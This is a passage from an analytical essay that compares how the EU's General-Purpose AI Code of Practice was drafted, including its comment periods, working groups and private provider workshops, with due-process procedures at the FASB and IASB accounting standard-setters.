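# The drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI compared with due process in accounting standard-setting

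## The Code of Practice and the accounting boards

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that AI developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote it in a process that ran from July 2024 to July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees developers of general-purpose AI, appointed them and organised their work. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) called the Code key to implementing the Act and noted the heated discussions around it.

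Accountants have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Two private boards, the FASB in the United States and the IASB for most other countries, write the rules companies follow when reporting their finances. Both boards must follow published steps, called due process, before issuing or changing a rule. Those steps allow the drafting of the Code to be judged against an existing process rather than an ideal one.

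### What the AI Act requires

A general-purpose AI model can competently do many different kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. The rules described here cover the model underneath a product such as ChatGPT, rather than the product itself. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, a model still in research or prototyping falls outside the Act until its developer places it on the EU market. A company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on that market is a provider.

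"Many different kinds of task" is a vague test, so the AI Office also uses a computing threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A much smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the other threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the group.

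Article 53 applies to every provider. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains four duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
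- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties only for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises much of this in short phrases such as "risk assessment and mitigation", and the law is not much more specific. It contains no list of tests and no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

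Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which fill in the detail. The Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and independent experts may "support the process". The legislators meant codes as a stopgap. Providers may rely on a code only until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when the Code appeared.

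A code needs an official verdict before it counts for anything. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate. As first enacted, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to go further and give a code "general validity" across the Union by a formal act. That power has gone. The amending regulation of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, replaced the paragraph with one under which the Commission assesses a code's adequacy and publishes the assessment, and no more. (Article 53 still contains the phrase "approved code of practice", so the adequacy assessment presumably now does the work of approval.)

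### What a signature does

The European Commission maintains in its questions and answers that the Code creates no new duties. The duties come from the Act and bind a provider whether or not it signs. Signing changes how a provider proves that it has met them, because a signatory can point to the Code's transparency and copyright chapters for Article 53 and its safety and security chapter for Article 55.

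Signing the Code gives a provider weaker protection than following a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities initially assume it complies. Signing the Code brings no such presumption, as PYMNTS reported from the Commission's guidelines, though the AI Office may take a provider's adherence into account. The Commission could therefore find a signatory in breach of the Act, and having signed the Code would not be a sufficient defence.

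Signatories get easier supervision. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and to trust them more because they are open about what they do. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Commitments under the Code can count in a provider's favour when the Commission sets a fine. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and if the text changes, the Commission will invite it to sign the new version.

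A provider that does not sign must show compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means", reporting its measures to the AI Office and explaining how they satisfy the Act. Meta chose this route, PPC Land reported. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, because the AI Office will know less about them. A provider can also combine the two routes by signing only part of the Code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories and adds that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

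If a company that rejected the Code still has to measure itself against it in a gap analysis, the Code serves as a benchmark for the whole industry, and its wording affects more than the signatories.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026. According to *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on the legal-news site Mondaq, the Commission can first require a provider to produce documents, and if these are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

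### The two boards

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private, non-profit body that has written American accounting standards since 1973. Its standards make up most of US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The board cannot punish anyone, but its standards bind listed companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, recognises them. The US government's NTIA explains this arrangement in *Financial Assurance* (2024). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron, lets the SEC treat a private body's standards as "generally accepted" if that body meets certain conditions, including keeping its standards current and being able to improve financial reporting and investor protection. The SEC also oversees the board's budget and keeps the authority to write accounting standards itself.

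The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), based in London, has set accounting standards for most other countries since 2001. It is part of the IFRS Foundation, also a non-profit, and its standards are called IFRS Accounting Standards. No global regulator imposes them. Each government or regulator decides whether to require them, and more than 140 jurisdictions now do. The European Union has required listed companies to use them for their group accounts since 2005, but a new standard takes effect there only after the EU has endorsed it, and the EU can leave parts out. The EU therefore has long experience of deciding whether to adopt rules written by a private expert body.

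### A gym and a safety claim

Suppose a gym sells 1,000 one-year memberships at €600 each on 1 December and closes its books on 31 December. How much did it earn?

The gym has €600,000 in the bank but has provided only one of the twelve months its members paid for. Under the revenue standard that the boards issued together in 2014, a company counts income as the customer receives the service. The gym has therefore earned €50,000. It records the other €550,000 as a liability because it still owes its members eleven months of access.

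The standard is the rule for measuring and presenting the figure. The disclosure is the revenue, the liability and the note on the method that the gym then publishes. In the audit, an independent accountant samples memberships, checks the contracts and payments, redoes the sums and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the standard. NTIA points out that audits of listed companies also cover the controls behind the figures. At the gym, that would mean whatever stops front-desk staff from backdating a contract.

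Now take the standard away. A second gym across the street, with the same prices and the same number of members, reports income of €600,000 and looks twelve times as successful. Neither gym has lied. An auditor could confirm that the money arrived, but would have no basis for calling one figure right and the other wrong, and an investor who compared the two would learn nothing except that their bookkeepers disagree. Disclosure and audit both lean on the standard. (They are necessary too, of course. Without disclosure there is nothing to audit, and without an audit the reader has only the gym's word.)

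A safety claim is a provider's statement that it has measured a model's risks and that they are acceptable. One provider might test whether its model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen by asking it each question in a set once, and get a useful answer 2% of the time. A second provider might test an identical model but allow ten attempts at each question, as a determined attacker would. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The providers would then publish figures of 2% and 18% for equally dangerous models. The figure also depends on whether the testers switch off the safeguards, what tools the model may use, and who decides that an answer counts as useful.

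Here too, a standard would have to fix the method, or at least require each provider to describe it in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. But a safety claim, unlike the gym's accounts, also includes a judgment about whether the result is good enough. An accounting standard sets out how to measure profit and leaves that judgment to investors. A provider that calls its risks acceptable has made the judgment itself, so an outsider needs criteria for assessing both the measurement and the judgment.

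Providers that sign the safety and security chapter make disclosures, mainly to the regulator. Each signatory describes in a Safety and Security Framework how it assesses and limits systemic risk, and sends the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. Together, these documents fairly closely resemble an audit of both controls and figures.

The AI Act itself makes some provision for comparability. Article 53 empowers the Commission to lay down methods of measurement and calculation "with a view to allowing for comparable and verifiable documentation". The article singles out the computing power used in training and the energy the model consumed, but not the results of safety tests.

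### Two questions, and why accounting

Did the drafting of the Code produce criteria that outsiders can use to compare and audit safety claims? How did industry influence the drafting?

The questions are connected because the companies that know most about testing these models are also the ones the criteria will constrain. A provider is likely to prefer the tests it already runs, or a criterion loose enough to allow them. The gym that booked €600,000 would likewise have had its own preferences about the revenue standard.

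Accounting seems a fair comparison for the Code because both depend on companies' own statements about matters that outsiders cannot observe. In both cases, private experts write the rules, a public authority decides whether to recognise them, and the companies affected have the best information and the strongest motive to influence the outcome in their favour. NTIA called financial accounting "an obvious referent for AI assurance". The accounting firm PwC told the agency that financial reporting was the gold standard, although PwC sells audits and is likely to favour that view.

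Accounting standard-setting is an imperfect benchmark. Enron had standards to follow, and a large audit firm signed its published accounts. NTIA says the American system has critics but has been "relatively effective", which seems about right. Accounting offers decades of practice at the same kind of task, with its failures on record.

Accounting standards are mandatory for listed companies, whereas the Code is voluntary. An American listed company that dislikes a FASB standard can complain, lobby or delist, but it must apply the standard while it remains listed. An AI provider can decline to sign the Code, though it must still comply with the Act. The experts who wrote the Code therefore needed the companies' consent in a way that an accounting board does not, and some concessions that would look like weakness in a board may have been necessary to get companies to sign. Since July 2026 the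 Commission has also been unable to extend the Code to all providers, a power that was the AI Act's closest equivalent to the SEC's recognition of the FASB. However, the difference is smaller than the word "voluntary" suggests as long as the AI Office expects companies that refused to sign to explain how their practices compare with the Code.

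## The steps of due process at the FASB and IASB

The IASB follows the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), which covers the process from choosing a project to reviewing a standard years after its issue. The board must take some steps every time. It may skip others if it explains why to the trustee committee that oversees its procedure, which the Foundation calls "comply or explain". The FASB's rules follow roughly the same order but leave more to the board's judgement.

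The steps serve four purposes. Some give the public notice of a rule before the board adopts it. Some give everyone equal access, with the same papers to read and the same text to comment on. Others require the board to answer objections, and others leave a record that outsiders can check.

Before issuing a standard, the IASB must:

- debate its proposals in public meetings;
- publish a draft and accept comments on it for a minimum period;
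- consider the comment letters in good time;
- consider whether to publish the draft again;
- consult its standing advisory bodies on its work plan and major projects.

The comply-or-explain steps are a discussion paper before a major project, a consultative group of outside specialists, public hearings, and fieldwork, in which the staff test a proposal with companies, auditors or investors. The mandatory list omits some items one might expect, such as the written reasons that accompany a standard, although other parts of the Handbook clearly presuppose them.

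### Choosing a project

At least every five years the IASB asks the public what it should work on, and normally allows 120 days for replies. It can add projects in between, but for a major one it must first consult its advisory council and a forum of national standard-setters. The board votes on new projects in a public meeting, by simple majority of the members present. At least 60% of the board must attend, so on a board of 14 as few as five members could add a project.

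Before that vote, the board has to establish that there is a problem. The IFRS Foundation tells it to consider whether companies report a type of transaction badly, how much this matters to investors, and how many companies and countries it affects. The expected benefits of a change must also outweigh its costs.

The board then normally publishes a discussion paper, which describes the problem, the possible solutions and the board's preliminary views. Readers normally get at least 120 days to respond. The board has no draft to defend at this point, so critics can still argue that it has misunderstood the problem or should not address it. The board may go straight to a draft standard if it is satisfied that it understands the problem and the possible solutions well enough, but it must report its reasons to the trustees' committee.

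### The exposure draft

An exposure draft is the full text of a proposed standard, published with the board's reasons for the proposals and a list of questions on which it particularly wants comments. In the gym example, a discussion paper might ask when a business has earned a membership fee. An exposure draft would state the proposed rule, and the gym's owner could use it to work out December's income. People can object to a rule much more precisely once they can calculate how it would affect them.

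The board normally allows at least 120 days for comment, or at least 90 for a package of minor corrections. If a matter is narrow and urgent, it can shorten the period to as little as 30 days with the approval of the trustees' committee. The trustees can allow less than that in exceptional circumstances, but the board can never skip the comment period.

Publishing an exposure draft takes more votes than starting a project. The IFRS Foundation's rules and constitution both require eight votes in favour if the board has 13 members or fewer, and nine if it has 14. Members cannot vote by proxy, and an abstention counts as a vote against.

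Anyone may send a comment letter, and the board publishes every letter on its website, except for passages whose publication would do harm, such as commercial secrets. The board is supposed to weigh the analysis and evidence in the letters rather than count them. Investors tend to write fewer letters than other groups, so the board has to seek out their views through surveys and meetings. The staff report what they learn in papers for the board's public meetings.

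The staff papers do much to make access equal. The staff write one for each technical question, with a recommendation, and normally send it to board members at least ten days before the meeting. They usually post the papers on the website too, and must report every year how much they have withheld and why. The board webcasts its meetings and keeps the recordings online.

Members can still discuss technical questions in private, but only in groups too small to block a decision. On a 14-member board, a standard needs nine votes to pass, so six members can block one and no more than five may meet privately. On a 12-member board, the limit is four.

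The board also normally shows the draft of a new standard to selected outsiders, such as members of a consultative group or other standard-setters, and asks them whether the text is clear and consistent. This editorial review is less open than the other channels. The IFRS Foundation does not treat it as a step in due process, and the board does not usually publish the reviewers' comments. A reviewer with an interest in the wording could presumably also ask for changes of substance.

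### Discussing it again, and perhaps publishing it again

When the comment period ends, the staff summarise the letters and the board reconsiders its proposals in public, a stage accountants call redeliberation. The board can change the proposals, hold more hearings or drop the project. If it abandons a major standard at this stage, it publishes a summary of the work and its reasons for stopping.

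By the end of redeliberation the text will differ from the exposure draft, sometimes by a lot. The board must then decide in a public meeting whether to publish it for comment again. Under the IFRS Foundation's test, the board considers whether the text now contains fundamental changes that nobody had a chance to comment on, because neither the draft nor the reasons published with it discussed them. The board also considers whether it would learn anything new from a second round. It may take into account the drawbacks of delay and any further consultation it has done since the draft. A second comment period normally lasts at least 90 days.

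Re-exposing a revised draft stops a board from consulting on one text and adopting another. The safeguard is fairly weak, because the board itself judges whether its changes call for another consultation, and after several years of work its members have an incentive to decide that they have heard enough. Boards do sometimes consult again, as they did on the revenue standard in the gym example. The FASB and the IASB published the first draft in June 2010, received nearly 1,000 letters, and published a revised draft for comment in November 2011, two and a half years before they issued the standard.

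### The vote and the reasons

Members cast their final votes in writing, outside the meetings, on a complete draft. The required majority is the same as for an exposure draft. If drafting reveals a point that the board never properly settled, the staff take it back to a public meeting.

With the standard, the board publishes a basis for conclusions that explains its choices and responds to comments on the draft. A gym chain that had argued for booking the whole fee at once could check whether the board had considered the argument and why it had rejected it. Years later, an auditor might use the same document to find out the purpose of an unclear paragraph. For a major standard, the board also publishes a feedback statement.

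A member who votes against a standard must explain why, and the board publishes that dissent with the basis for conclusions. Members can dissent only from the standard as a whole, and the IFRS Foundation calls the hurdle for dissenting "deliberately high". A member who is outvoted on one point is expected to vote for the standard if it improves financial reporting overall. A standard without dissents may therefore contain decisions that several members opposed, and an outsider would have to check the meeting recordings to find out.

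The board must also assess the likely effects of its proposals, including costs and benefits. It looks at how companies' accounts will change, whether readers will be able to compare companies and years more easily, and how much companies and readers will have to spend. It does not have to put a figure on the overall effect. For a major standard, the analysis is a separate report.

### After the standard takes effect

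Once companies have applied a new standard or a major amendment for some time, the board must carry out a post-implementation review. The review normally starts within five years of the date the rules took effect. The board publishes a request for information, normally allows at least 120 days for replies, and compares the feedback with the expectations it recorded in the effects analysis when it issued the standard.

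The IFRS Foundation asks the board to check whether benefits to readers are significantly lower than expected, for instance because companies apply the standard in very different ways, and whether costs are significantly higher. The board may decide that neither problem calls for action, but it has to publish its reasons.

Anyone who thinks the board has broken its own procedure can complain, but disagreeing with the accounting is not enough for a complaint to succeed. The Foundation publishes the complaint on its website under the complainant's name, followed by the staff's report and the answer of the trustees' committee. If the board has not yet issued the standard, it cannot finish the current phase of the project until the committee has dealt with the complaint. A standard already issued remains valid, even if the breach was real. An American court, by contrast, can strike down a federal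 regulation because the agency wrongly skipped public comment.

### Where the FASB differs

The FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011), in the version amended to February of that year, contain most of the same steps: public meetings, an exposure draft with reasons, public comment letters and a written ballot. The main differences, with one later change to the way the board sets its agenda, are these:

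| | IASB | FASB |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a project | Majority of members present, in public | Majority of the board, in public (the chair alone until 2013) |
| Discussion paper | Normal for a major project; the board explains if it skips one | Optional |
| Comment on an exposure draft | Normally at least 120 days; 90 for minor packages; 30 if narrow and urgent | Generally 60 days or more for a major change, 25 or more for a narrower one, 25 or fewer for minor corrections |
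| Votes to issue a standard | 8 on a board of up to 13; 9 on a board of 14 | 4 on a full board of 7 |
| Publishing a revised draft | The board must consider it, using a set test | No set test |
| Review after issue | Mandatory, normally within five years | A general commitment to review past decisions |

Until 2013 the FASB's chair decided which projects the board took on, after consulting colleagues. This rule changed because it gave the chair a great deal of power. IAS Plus' *FAF approves change to FASB/GASB agenda-setting process and reappointment of Marc Siegel* (2013) reported that the board's trustees moved the decision to a majority vote in a public meeting to make the process more transparent. The Journal of Accountancy's *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (2013) called the new arrangement more collaborative.

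The FASB went back to requiring a supermajority in 1991, to try to slow down controversial standards, and returned to a simple majority in 2002, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. A standard can pass at the FASB by one vote, with four of seven members (57%) in favor, while the IASB requires nine of 14 (64%).

The FASB's comment periods look very short beside the IASB's, though in practice they are often longer than the rules suggest. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *FASB prepares GAAP codification cleanup for comment* (2024) reported that the FASB allowed 90 days for comment on more than 30 small corrections in September 2024. The board's rules pointed to 25 days or fewer. It chose 60 days for a set of fixes to the hedging rules, according to CFO Dive. The board also gives people more time when several proposals are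 open at once. In November 2024, it extended the deadlines on three proposals into the following March and April, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 6 Meeting* (2024).

The FASB also publishes drafts a second time, although it has no set test for doing so. In May 2014 it took up a project on interim reports, the accounts companies publish during the year, and it issued a proposal about seven years later. When the board returned to the proposal, board member Christine Botosan said there had been "a heck of a lot of changes" and that the public would have to see it again. Thomson Reuters' *FASB to re-expose proposal on interim disclosure rules for public comment* quoted her as saying that a new round would give her enough information to vote. Her reasoning is close to the IASB's question of whether a board would learn anything new.

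Under its rules, the FASB prints any member's objections in the exposure draft, along with the names of those who voted for it. The draft on accounting for government grants included objections from Botosan, a board member. According to Bloomberg Law's *Financial Accounting Board to Craft an Agenda Tied to Feedback*, she objected that investors had wanted fewer options and more comparable accounts, while the amendments would "codify almost all the existing diversity in practice". Before writing a comment letter, anyone could read that criticism from someone who had attended the discussions.

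The FASB's public file contains minutes, comment letters, research reports and the members' ballots, but not internal memoranda, whereas the IASB publishes most of its staff papers. Anyone may ask the FASB in writing to re-examine an existing standard. The FASB must reply to every request, and both the request and the reply go into the file. An IASB committee takes questions about how to apply the IASB's standards and must explain its reasons publicly when it decides that no change to the rules is needed.

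These procedures are still in use. PwC described the FASB's current sequence in its accounting podcast as an exposure draft, a staff summary of the feedback for a public meeting, further deliberations and a final vote. Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 3 Meeting* reports that the board was still sending its proposals to a written ballot in June 2026.

### IFRS 18

IFRS 18, the IASB's standard on how companies present their income statement, shows how long due process takes and what comments can change. Many companies report an operating profit, roughly what they earn from their main business before interest and tax, but the international standards did not previously say how to calculate it. In a sample of 100 companies, the IASB found that more than 60 reported an operating profit and that they calculated it in at least nine different ways, which made the figures hard to compare.

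The board issued an exposure draft in December 2019 without first publishing a discussion paper on the income statement as a whole, although a 2017 paper on disclosure had covered some of the same topics. Comments were due by 30 June 2020, but when the pandemic arrived the board extended the deadline to 30 September. This gave people more than nine months to respond, well over twice the minimum. The board received more than 200 comment letters and spent most of the next three years discussing them in public.

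The main idea survived. The final standard contains a definition of operating profit that all companies must use. Companies that quote their own "adjusted" profit figures to investors must now explain many of them in a note to the accounts and reconcile them with the official figures, and because the note is part of the accounts, the auditor has to check it. Several other proposals changed or disappeared:

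- The draft would have made companies separate the associates and joint ventures that are integral to their business from those that are not. (These are businesses a company influences or controls jointly with others, but does not control alone.) The board dropped the distinction.
- The draft defined "unusual" income and expenses and required companies to disclose them. Respondents disagreed about the definition, and the board abandoned the proposal.
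- Companies can sort their running costs by type, such as wages, or by purpose, such as administration. The draft would have banned most mixtures of the two. The board allowed mixtures, and cut back the extra detail it wanted from companies that sort by purpose.

These changes made the standard easier for companies to apply, but at least two of them probably reduced comparability. Companies can still decide, within limits, which expenses to call unusual. The board consulted selected groups on some of its revised decisions in 2022 but did not publish a second exposure draft. That seems a fair use of the test, since most of the changes removed or softened proposals that people had already been able to comment on.

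The IASB issued IFRS 18 on 9 April 2024, more than four years after the exposure draft. Companies must apply it to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. Under the current Handbook, the post-implementation review should normally begin by the start of 2032, some 12 years after the draft. The Code's drafters had about a year to write the whole text.

### How the Handbook was itself put out for comment

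The trustees' committee consults on changes to the Handbook much as the IASB consults on a standard. The IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026) lists what the committee proposed, what respondents thought and what the committee decided. The previous edition dated from 2020, before the Foundation created a second board, for sustainability reporting standards, and the committee wanted to bring that board under the same rules. It published a draft in December 2024, allowed 100 days for comment and received 39 letters. It discussed the letters in June 2025 and March 2026, and the new Handbook appeared in April 2026.

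The letters changed the committee's proposal for post-implementation reviews. Under the old rule, a review was due after companies had applied a standard for two years. The committee proposed to start a review once there was enough information, with no deadline. Many respondents objected that this would make the timing too uncertain, and some feared that later reviews would be less effective. The committee kept its principle but added that a review is expected to start within five years, and a board that wants to wait longer must now explain why. Respondents also worried that the reviews would be limited to finding "fatal flaws". The committee removed the wording that had given this impression and linked the reviews to each standard's objectives as well as its effects analysis.

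The committee conceded less on private meetings. A small group of sustainability board members works on a set of industry-specific reporting standards. The group meets in private and does not publish its papers, and some respondents objected to both practices. The committee kept the arrangement because companies do not have to follow these standards. It made clear that the full board takes the decisions in public, and that the usual procedure would apply if the standards became mandatory.

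In a change that got less attention, the committee deleted a rule on when to publish a revised draft. Under that rule, the boards gave more weight to changes in how companies measure something than to changes in what they disclose. The committee deleted it partly because the sustainability board deals only with disclosure.

A weakness of the IFRS Foundation's account of the letters is that it attributes views to "a few", "some" or "many" respondents without giving numbers or names. With only 39 letters, the committee could easily have counted.

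## How the Code was drafted and who could take part

The AI Act gave the drafters of the Code nine months from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, so the text was due by 2 May 2025. They finished ten weeks late. The short deadline explains many of the participants' complaints, such as having two weeks to comment on a draft, but not why the process was least open in its final stage, when the drafters had more time than planned.

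### The call of 30 July 2024

The AI Office issued two invitations on 30 July 2024. The first was a consultation in which any interested party could answer questions about the Code's contents. CAIDP's *European AI Office Launches Key Initiatives for Trustworthy General Purpose AI Models* gave its closing date as 10 September and mentioned a "carte blanche" section for anything the questions had missed. The AI Office received almost 430 submissions, which were to form the basis of the first draft. The consultation served roughly the same purpose as an IASB discussion paper, but it lasted six weeks in late summer instead of 120 days and offered no preliminary views to comment on.

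The second invitation was to people who wanted a part in the drafting itself. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave them until 25 August, less than four weeks, to sign up. It admitted:

- model providers that operated in the EU or could show genuine steps towards doing so;
- other companies and trade associations, on the same condition, if they also had a legitimate interest in the Code;
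- academics, independent experts and expert organisations from anywhere in the world, if they could prove their expertise;
- civil society and rightsholder groups with a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented the people affected.

Organisations also had to appear in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations. The AI Office paid nobody for taking part.

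These conditions were somewhat harder for campaign groups to meet than for companies. A developer with no European business could qualify if it planned to do business there, but a campaign group needed a European office unless it was admitted as an expert organisation. The AI Office encouraged groups that represented only themselves to work through a larger association. The IASB sets no such conditions on who can submit comment letters.

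The participants first met on 30 September, online. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), nearly 1,000 people attended, all of them eligible applicants who had signed up by the August deadline. The Commission has generally used a figure of about 1,000 since then, and it includes government representatives and observers. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gave a figure of more than 1,400. (The difference is about the number of responses to the opening consultation, so perhaps someone added the two together.)

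### Four working groups and three drafts

The participants, known collectively as the plenary, divided into four working groups, and anyone could join as many as they liked:

- Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, and held separate meetings on each from January.
- Working Group 2 covered how providers should identify and assess systemic risks.
- Working Group 3 covered technical ways of reducing those risks, including protecting models against theft.
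- Working Group 4 covered risk management inside the company, including the reporting of serious incidents.

The chairs and vice-chairs, whom the AI Office had picked from volunteers, ran the meetings and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment.

| Version | Published | Comments due | Days for comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
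| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | – | 0 |

Each of the Code's three comment periods was shorter than the 30 days that the IASB can allow for a narrow and urgent matter, and the Code was not narrow. Together they came to 60 days, half the IASB's normal minimum of 120 days for a single draft. The total equals the FASB's 60 days for a major change, but that period is also for a single draft.

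The first deadline gave participants the fourteen days that the AI Office had promised in its call, but they had less time to prepare for the meetings. The chairs published the first draft on a Thursday and the working groups began discussing it the following Monday, according to the dates in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), so an organisation with one person on the subject had only Friday and the weekend to read it.

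The second comment period was the longest, but it ran over Christmas and New Year. Written comments closed on 15 January, partway through the working group meetings. The governance group met on 16 January and the copyright group on 17 January, so anyone whose view changed during those discussions could no longer say so in the survey.

The chairs also had little time. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024) and published the second draft three weeks after comments closed. The IASB spent most of three years on the letters about IFRS 18. It is hard to believe that anyone weighed all the submissions properly in three weeks while also rewriting the text, although the chairs did describe each draft as a work in progress.

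The third draft took longer. The Commission had told participants to expect it in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March, with an executive summary and an interactive website to make commenting easier. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described this as the last drafting round, after which the chairs would use the feedback to finalise the Code.

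### What participants could do

Written comments were the most equal channel, because every participant could fill in the same online survey on the same draft. But in the call the AI Office said only that the chairs would "synthesise" the comments, and did not promise to publish them. The IASB publishes comment letters, so a company's critics can read its arguments and answer them before the board decides.

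Participation in the live plenary meetings was restricted. The fullest account is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl. Participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office would normally take the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation that took part, said there was no chat function, only emojis for reacting to speakers. Other sources told the investigators that the organisers sometimes "side-stepped" controversial questions.

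The Commission gave a more favourable account, saying that participants at the November meetings could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in polls. Both accounts can be true, because participants could apply for a speaking slot. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the deadline for applying sometimes passed before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

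Sorting questions by popularity is a sensible way to run an online meeting with hundreds of people, but it is a poor way to find flaws in a technical text, because one that only a single engineer had noticed would probably not have made the top ten. The IASB's rule is to weigh comments rather than count them.

Participants also had trouble finding out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards, hoping to find allies.

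Member states took part separately, through the AI Board. The chairs presented the first draft to the Board's steering group on general-purpose AI on 27 November, and outlined their work to the full Board on 10 December. The next day they met the European Parliament's working group on the implementation of the Act. The European Commission's timetable, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission was still updating, listed further meetings with the steering group in January and March 2025 but no other meeting with the Parliament. The AI Office also invited public bodies from around the world to attend the plenary as observers.

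### The provider workshops

Model providers could use nearly all of these channels, and they also had private workshops with the chairs. The AI Office announced the workshops openly in its call. It reasoned that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code, and Article 56 of the AI Act does name them first.

The first workshop for providers took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the other participants saw a draft. The chairs led the discussion with questions, some of which could draw on providers' consultation responses. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) stated that the Chatham House rule would apply, so those present could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission later named the workshop and the consultation as sources for the first draft. The timetable had one round of provider workshops for each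 stage of the drafting, and had reached the fourth by the end of March 2025.

To make up for the closed meetings, the AI Office promised minutes in the July call and again in October, and said in December that they "will be shared with all plenary participants". At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants had not received them. The investigators asked the Commission for comment and had received no reply by publication. The sources are anonymous, so some minutes may have gone out that these people did not see. Even complete minutes would have left out names, so participants could have learned that someone objected to a measure, but not whether the objector was the company with the most to lose from it.

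Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission had announced in March that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for downstream industry, the companies that build products on other firms' models. A single meeting that late could not achieve as much as four spread over the whole process, the first of them held before there was a draft.

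It was reasonable to meet the providers separately, because they know things about testing large models that nobody else does and would not discuss some of them in front of competitors or several hundred strangers. The IASB has a similar need and meets it partly through fieldwork, but its extra outreach is to investors, who write fewer comment letters than companies do. The extra meetings on the Code were with the providers, who already had the largest policy teams of any participants.

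### Outnumbered or favoured?

In January 2025, at a private meeting with the Commission, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that technology companies had "structural advantages" throughout the drafting process.

Google was right about the numbers. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The reported list of those invited to the provider workshops included 15 American companies, nearly half the total, so the list must have had a little over 30 names. Among them were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with European developers such as Mistral AI. The investigators put the remaining organisations at about 350, a mixture of rights groups, other companies, small firms and universities.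 Providers were therefore about one organisation in twelve. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a critical paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, went further and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". This is an exaggeration, because the chairs had to be academics or other independent experts.

Being outnumbered mattered in the working groups, where votes decided which questions the chairs heard. A few dozen developers could not outvote several hundred other participants on a copyright question, for example, if the others agreed. It mattered much less for the text of the Code, which the chairs wrote and participants never voted on. Influence over the text depended on how much of the chairs' time a participant got and how well prepared that participant was, and on this point the campaign groups have much the stronger argument. The 350 others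 were also not a bloc opposed to the developers, since many were businesses with their own worries about regulation.

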